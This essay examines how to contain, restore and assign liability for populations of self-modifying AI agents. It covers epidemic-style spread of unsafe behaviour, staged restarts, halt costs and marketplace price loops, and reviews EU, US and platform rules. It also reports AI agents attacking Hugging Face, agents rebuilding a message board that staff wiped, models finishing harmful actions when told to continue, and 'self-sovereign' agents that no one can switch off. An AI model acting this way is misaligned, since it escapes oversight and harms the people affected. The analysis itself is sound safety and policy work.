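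This would be harder in a real marketplace. In the main comparisons, the researchers supplied correct alerts, every message and action passed through their software, and the agents did not try to evade it. Containment usually took about 0.2 seconds, but when the researchers spread 63 agents across 63 simulated sites, the central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. Airlock then prevented all further harm in only one of 22 runs, although it never wrongly reported that a fault was contained. A marketplace also can't record what agents tell each other elsewhere, so its trace will have gaps that only owners and developers can fill.

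### Why the source has to be closed

A failure can persist even when each affected agent passes it to fewer than one other on average, because some agents start behaving unsafely by themselves. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) adapt an epidemic model to describe this in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. In the model, other agents pick up the unsafe behaviour from those that started it, and affected agents later recover or are isolated. The outcome depends on R, the average number of others that one affected agent affects before it recovers. A single case can set off a very large outbreak if R is above 1, while each outbreak dies out if R is below 1.

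Suppose R is 0.8 and agents recover after one round. A single case leads to 0.8 further cases on average, then 0.64, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, including the first. Now suppose that 10 new cases also arise from outside in each round. If Nₜ is the number of agents affected in round t, then

Nₜ₊₁ = 0.8 Nₜ + 10

The number of affected agents settles at 50, because 50 agents produce 40 new cases each round and the source adds 10. It stays there indefinitely, though the affected agents are not always the same ones. Halving R to 0.4 lowers the number to about 17, but only closing the source brings it to zero. If the source were closed with R still at 0.8, the number would fall from 50 to below one in 18 rounds.

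The source might be an infected tool library, which an operator can take offline, or it might be the agents' ordinary work. If agents keep learning from customer ratings to give unnecessary refunds, new cases will appear until somebody changes what the ratings reward. Wu and colleagues did not measure R in a real population, and it would vary with the kind of change and how closely the agents are connected.

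### Why restoring is harder than restarting

Restoring an agent means returning it to a version from before the harmful change, whereas restarting it runs the same version again with the same memory and tools. The right version to restore differs between agents. Of the 640 agents affected after six hours, 320 picked up the change in the last hour, so copies of them saved just over an hour ago would not contain it. The 10 agents where it began need copies more than six hours old. An overseer who gave every agent the same recent backup would put the change back into some of them.

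A fault can remain in an agent's memory after containment has succeeded. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, a household assistant had already read a corrupted schedule when the alert came. Airlock stopped the assistant from sending wrong commands to a lamp, but the assistant answered none of its 45 questions correctly because the corrupted schedule was still in its memory.

A restored agent can also catch the change again, since recovery in Wu and colleagues' model gives no immunity. If the harmful script is still in a shared folder, the agent may soon download it again. Cleaning only the shared folder isn't enough either. After staff wiped the message board used by OpenAI's agents, the agents soon built a new one because nobody had changed them. The operator should clean shared files and tools while affected agents are still isolated, then restore the agents before reconnecting them.

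A failure can also return through unfinished work. Wu and colleagues gave four models the record of a task that another model had steered towards a harmful action. The record stopped just before that action, and the instruction was "Continue". The models carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios, compared with harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks. They caused less harm when asked directly for the same action. The researchers had made the records with a model altered to refuse less, and ran each scenario once per condition, so the percentages are a poor guide to natural failures. Even so, restarting an interrupted task from the owner's original request is safer than resuming it halfway.

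A restored agent may also repeat an action. Suppose an agent orders a coffee machine and its owner then restores a copy saved a minute before the order. The restored agent has no record of the order, so it may place another. Many shops recognise an exact repeat of a request, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may write a slightly different request, which the shop treats as new. It cites tests in which restoring agents to an earlier state led to double payments. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, rerunning work from an earlier state also repeated 25 actions in the outside world. Before a restored agent resumes, somebody should compare its records with those of its bank and the shops it uses.

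### Reopening in stages

Tomašev and colleagues would resume full operation only after someone had identified the problem and, where necessary, contained it. The repair may still have missed some agents. If 50 out of 100,000 agents still have the harmful change and the first 1,000 to be restarted are chosen at random, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 are among them, so seeing no problems in that group is weak evidence that the repair worked. With a first group of 10,000, the chance of including none of the 50 falls to about 0.5%.

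Each stage also has to last long enough for monitors to detect a missed case. If the number of agents with the change doubles every hour and monitors notice it once 16 agents are affected, one missed agent will take four hours to trigger an alarm. Stock exchanges also allow for some uncertainty about how long a pause needs to last. According to FINRA, the market where a share is listed can extend a five-minute trading pause by another five minutes if buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance.

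### What a halt costs

Every halt, even an unnecessary one, disrupts the people who rely on agents. An agent might stop after booking a flight but before booking the hotel, or fail to reorder someone's medicine. Small firms without staff to take over could lose a day's trade. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity from a full pause, so the platform and its users have to agree beforehand on what is essential. Owners also need a way to finish urgent tasks themselves.

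Weaker evidence is enough to justify a halt when the investigation will take longer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that 640 agents hold a harmful change, and that the number affected would double every hour. Each further affected agent would cost $100, and a halt costs $20,000 an hour. If staff can find out in an hour whether the change is harmful, letting the agents run until then risks 640 more affected agents. The expected loss is $12,800, so a halt isn't worth it. If staff need three hours, the change could reach 4,480 more agents. The expected loss is then $89,600, compared with $60,000 for the halt.

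Pausing only the purchases that depend on the suspect script can avoid much of this cost. If that costs $1,000 an hour, it is worthwhile in both cases. In an emergency, Tomašev and colleagues would also consider disabling the tools that agents use to modify themselves. Agents could then keep trading without using those tools to adopt new changes, but those already affected would still need to be isolated.

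### Barriers around and within the market

Barriers built in advance can limit a failure before anyone responds. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing an agent market into smaller ones, with monitored gateways between them. Suppose a market of 100,000 agents has 100 sections of 1,000. If a change starts in 10 agents in one section and the number affected doubles every hour, it would fill that section in just under seven hours, then stop unless it got through a gateway. Without the barriers, it would reach all 100,000 agents in a little over 13 hours if growth never slowed.

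A barrier between the agent market and the wider economy limits losses. If agents trade in their own currency and the operator lets them exchange a total of at most $500,000 a day for ordinary money, affected agents can't take out more than that. Honest owners' withdrawals count toward the same limit.

Operators should also test their barriers. Wu and colleagues examined public systems for evaluating agents, which normally run each test in its own container, a closed-off software environment. In one system, two containers that appeared separate could exchange data because the software connected both to the same network by default. Turning off the receiving container's network access blocked the transfer.

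### Agents without a single off switch

All these steps assume that somebody can stop the affected agents. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, notes that this was possible during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The models behind the attack ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so a person could have cut the power as a last resort. The newsletter also predicts the arrival of what the AI researcher Dawn Song calls "self-sovereign" agents, which would pay for their own computing and would not depend on machines in any single place.

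The author thinks that self-sovereign agents are inevitable and that today's leading systems may already have the necessary abilities. The essay offers less evidence than this confidence suggests. It describes no agent that supports itself this way, and notes that the July agents did not copy their models or try to obtain other computers. It also reports that some people, a few of them wealthy, say they intend to release self-sovereign agents, which could make such agents appear sooner whatever the large AI companies do.

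A milder version of this problem already exists with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. Each owner can stop their own copy, but nobody can stop them all. If a harmful change spread among these copies, an overseer would have to persuade thousands of owners to act, or ask the services the copies use to block them.

Cost is the main natural limit on agents with no owner, because large models are expensive to run. An agent that spends $100 a day on computing, earns $90 and has $3,000 saved could run for 300 days. If payment companies froze its savings and blocked its income, it would stop when its prepaid computing ran out. Hyperdimensional proposes lasting identifiers for agents, a blacklist for those that commit crimes, and powers to freeze their assets.

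The author opposes a complete ban, arguing that it would drive law-abiding agents into crime. This argument is reasonable for agents that are already loose, but it is a weak reason to let people release more. Freezing assets works only if most payment and computing companies take part. If an agent has no owner, nobody is responsible for restoring a clean version or paying for the damage.

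## Assigning responsibility among owners, platforms and governments

Harm can go unpaid even when every agent has an owner. Suppose three shops, Ash, Birch and Cedar, sell the same electric heater for $40 in one marketplace, and each has an agent that resets its price once a day. Ash's agent charges 1% less than Cedar. Birch's agent has learned that customers will pay for fast delivery, so it has rewritten its own rule and now charges 6% more than Ash. Cedar's agent matches Birch. Each trip round this loop multiplies the price by

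0.99 × 1.06 = 1.0494

After two weeks, the heater costs about $79 at Birch and Cedar and $74 at Ash. All three owners had forbidden their agents to raise a price by more than 5% a day, and no agent did. If each shop sells ten heaters a day, buyers pay about $7,300 more over the two weeks than they would have at $40.

Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' programs tracked each other's prices. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) recounts that a biology textbook ended up listed at $23,698,655.93. A price like that harms nobody because nobody pays it. The heater price is worse because people who are cold will pay $79.

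### The problem of many hands

Birch's new rule set off the price rise. Before that, Birch matched Ash's price, and the loop lowered prices by 1% a day. But prices would also have stopped rising if Cedar had kept a fixed price, or if Ash had undercut Cedar by 6%. The harm depended on all three rules, so testing Birch's agent alone would not have revealed it.

The platform operator was best placed to notice the problem early, since it had all three price histories and could have seen prices climbing at the same rate while costs stayed flat. Any of the owners could have stopped the rise without understanding it. If Cedar had capped its price at $60, the rise would have ended within ten days at all three shops. But no owner had much reason to set a cap, because each was earning more.

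Philosophers call this the "problem of many hands", a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in 1980 when writing about public officials. People usually blame someone who knew about a harm, could have prevented it and did something wrong. When many contribute, there may be nobody who meets all three conditions. The heater shops could have prevented the harm but didn't know about it. The operator could have known about it and prevented it, but set no prices. Tomašev and colleagues use the phrase to explain why accountability is hard to track among large numbers of agents.

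Competition law probably wouldn't help the buyers. American and European law forbid competitors from coordinating prices, but a shop that responds independently to a rival's price is not normally coordinating with it.

### Four ways to divide $7,300

A court or a marketplace could still decide that somebody should repay the buyers. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | Ash pays | Birch pays | Cedar pays | Operator pays |
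|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop returns what it overcharged | $2,130 | $2,590 | $2,590 | $0 |
| The shops pay equal shares | $2,440 | $2,440 | $2,440 | $0 |
| The shop that made the last change pays | $0 | $7,310 | $0 | $0 |
| The operator pays | $0 | $0 | $0 | $7,310 |

It would be unfair to make Birch pay for everything just because it changed its rule last. If Cedar had changed last, prices would have risen in the same way, and Cedar would have owed everything.

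Splitting the bill can also discourage prevention. Suppose a $3,000 check would have prevented the whole $7,310 loss. No shop would buy it to avoid a bill of $2,440 or $2,590, but an operator facing the full amount would. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In a marketplace, that will often be the operator.

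If the operator always repays buyers itself, shops have no reason to be careful, and the operator will recover its costs by charging every seller higher fees. A reasonable compromise would have the operator repay buyers promptly, then reclaim the money from any owner who ignored its warnings. This requires identifiers that can be traced to an owner, and deposits or insurance to ensure the money is available.

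### Tools in the eyes of the law

Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of the law of agency, rejects the comparison between an AI agent and a legal agent, such as a broker who acts for a client. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews her argument with approval. On this view, an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and is legally the agent of neither, even if it can operate independently.

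If an agent is only its owner's tool, the owner can't escape blame by pointing at the software. That is useful when one agent does something plainly wrong. It helps the heater buyers less, because on this view three owners each set a lawful price.

Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, uses the law of agency mainly to identify what can go wrong, and looks to software design for remedies. Riedl argues that dividing a system into clients, which make requests, and servers, which decide whether to carry them out, handles several of these problems, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. For example, a marketplace's server could refuse to list a heater above a certain price, whatever the shop's agent requested. Riedl's approach doesn't settle who should choose that price.

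A lawsuit against OpenAI may test how courts treat the autonomy of agents. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI broke California's law against computer intrusion, and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. The case is relatively simple because one company ran all the attacking agents, so a ruling against OpenAI would not establish how to divide a loss among unrelated parties. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

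### When a changed system counts as a new one in Europe

The EU's AI Act has the most developed rules on systems that change after release. These rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Before selling one, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

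An AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification." In the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change after release is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the developer specified them in advance and documented them. The table applies this test to an invented agent that screens job applications.

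| Change | Planned? | Effect | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within limits that the developer documented | Yes | As expected | No |
| A note on how one manager likes summaries laid out | No | None on compliance or purpose | No |
| A lesson that graduates of one university stay longer | No | Could bias the screening | Probably |
| A new routine that picks which current staff to dismiss | No | New purpose | Yes |

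The EU AI Act's test for substantial modification is better suited to software that people update than to agents that update themselves. Under Article 25, a firm that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes over the developer's duties. If an employer's agent learned a rule about graduates by itself, the employer could argue that the developer built it to learn, while the developer could point to the employer's data as the source of the rule. The definition refers to "a change", so it is unclear how it applies to a hundred small changes that are individually harmless.

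Developers must also monitor their systems after sale and correct problems they find. Article 72 of the Act requires this monitoring to cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from such interactions. But each developer monitors only its own systems and their interactions, and nobody has to combine the results. The Act's list of "operators" includes developers, professional users, importers and distributors, but not marketplaces that only host other people's agents.

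These rules would not cover the heater shops anyway, because the Act treats pricing life and health insurance as a high-risk use, but not pricing household goods. A household that uses a shopping agent for its own purchases also has no duties as a user, and the Act mostly exempts free and open-source systems that are not high-risk.

The European Union's duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026, and National Law Review reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade federation, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

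Europe's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, matters sooner, since it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. That would help someone whose self-modified agent ordered the wrong medicine, but not the heater buyers, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not overpayment.

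### A plan of changes for medical software

American regulators have more experience approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it later. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the intended changes, explain how they will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Manufacturers can make changes that follow the approved plan without another application, but they may need to submit one for other changes.

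For example, a program that looks for tumours in X-rays might be allowed to retrain on images from new hospitals as long as it still finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. This permission would not cover learning to look for fractures.

The law also guards against gradual decline. Many devices reach the market because they are comparable to an older one. If the older device has a plan for changes, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. This resembles the fixed baseline that Feng and colleagues found useful in their simulations of medical software.

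The European exception for planned changes rests on the same idea. In the United States, however, the regulator approves the plan, whereas the AI Act lets the developers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves. Neither approach suits an agent whose developer can't list next month's changes. A plan could instead specify the kinds of change the agent may make, for instance by allowing new notes and price comparisons but no new spending rules. Birch's agent would probably have followed such a plan. Its new rule was an ordinary pricing decision and became harmful only because of what Ash and Cedar were doing.

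### What the White House Accord asks of six companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The companies committed to use controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, employ staff with enough authority to prevent unintended hacking, undergo independent audits, and have a board committee review progress.

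According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then.

There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The commitments are voluntary, and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce them, though Trump called them "morally binding". The government's task force has also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

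None of this deals directly with populations of agents that have many owners, though it may help indirectly, since an auditor could ask Meta whether its Muse agents become less safe as they gather memories. But nobody has promised to examine what happens when a Muse, a Dot and a shop's own agent interact. Amazon, which runs one of the largest marketplaces, is not a signatory, and the accord could hardly bind the thousands of people who run OpenClaw at home.

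### Guidance for organisations that use agents

Other government work in 2026 concerns the organisations that use agents. In January, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do, make named people accountable for it, add technical controls and help users understand their responsibilities. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on security and on how agents identify themselves. Common identifiers would make it easier to find the owners of the heater agents, but would not settle the owners' obligations.

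The Australian study comes closest to addressing the problem of many owners. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how far the agents fall under a common authority. In "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them. In "federated governance", several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none of them controls the whole. In "open environments", there is no central authority. At each step, the organisation that deployed an agent has access to fewer of the useful controls.

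The heater market is federated if the marketplace has rules about pricing. If the shops sold through their own websites, the market would be open, and no operator would have seen the three prices side by side. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk and where nobody can, but they make no policy recommendations and don't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents.

### Leaving it to the platforms

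Platform operators have the strongest practical claim to govern agent markets, because they already see the offers and control who enters, wherever an agent's owner lives. In the heater case, one rule would have been enough, such as reviewing any price that rises more than 25% in a week without a rise in costs.

But an operator may profit from the harm it is supposed to prevent. A marketplace that took 10% of each sale would have earned about $730 extra from the heaters. Making operators pay for such losses would correct this incentive, but only where a law or court required them to pay.

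An operator also has authority only over its own platform. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If Ash, Birch and Cedar had sold through three different marketplaces, each operator would have seen only one shop keeping up with its competitors.

### Limiting the size of the group

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that the law should ban large swarms of AI agents. He says that agents need human supervision and that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". The attack on Hugging Face is one of his main examples.

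Davenport also cites a Google DeepMind article that draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. The article describes ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing a shared resource. According to Davenport, its plan is for agents to monitor each other, but it admits that nobody has worked out how. His doubts about that plan are reasonable, because AI judges often share the blind spots of the systems they judge.

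A limit on the number of agents would work best against a single company that runs thousands at once. It would also restrict useful projects like OpenAI's, which used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The limit would need careful wording, because a ban on deliberate teams would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were supposed to be working separately.

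In a market the proposal fails because limiting the number of agents per owner doesn't limit the total. Three agents were enough to double the price of a heater, and each had an owner with only one agent to watch. The ten million people who set up a Muse would also comply with a limit of ten agents each. To limit the total, a government would have to restrict how many people could use agents in the same market, and Davenport doesn't suggest how.

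### Separating the powers

Baronchelli, a co-author of the naming-game study, starts from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an "actor", who acts for another person, and an "author", who authorised the act. An agreement that the actor makes with authority binds the author. In this sense, an AI agent's owner is the author of every bargain the agent strikes. But thousands of bargains together produce going prices and standard terms that no owner authorised, and later bargains have to fit them.

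Baronchelli prefers to divide powers among institutions, as existing markets do, rather than give them to a single sovereign, which was Hobbes's remedy for disorder. Such an arrangement succeeds if a person harmed by the combined result of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. In the case of the heaters, the operator might freeze the price, an outside authority might investigate, and a court might decide who repays the buyers. This would keep the operator from judging a price rise that had earned it money.

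Baronchelli's own evidence points to a difficulty with that test, since people who don't know they have lost money won't look for someone to put it right. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace called Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In some runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. Those with the stronger model got better prices. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with the weaker model rated their deals as about equally fair.

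At least one institution therefore needs the power to investigate without waiting for a complaint, and to order a remedy even if nobody broke a rule. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority already has a similar power over ordinary markets. It can examine a whole market and impose changes without proving that any firm broke the law, which is useful when many parties together cause a harm.

The strongest objection to separate powers is delay. A British market investigation can take 18 months, but the heater's price doubled in two weeks. The operator would still have to act first, on evidence that might be wrong. The investigators could then decide whether it was right to step in and who should bear the cost.
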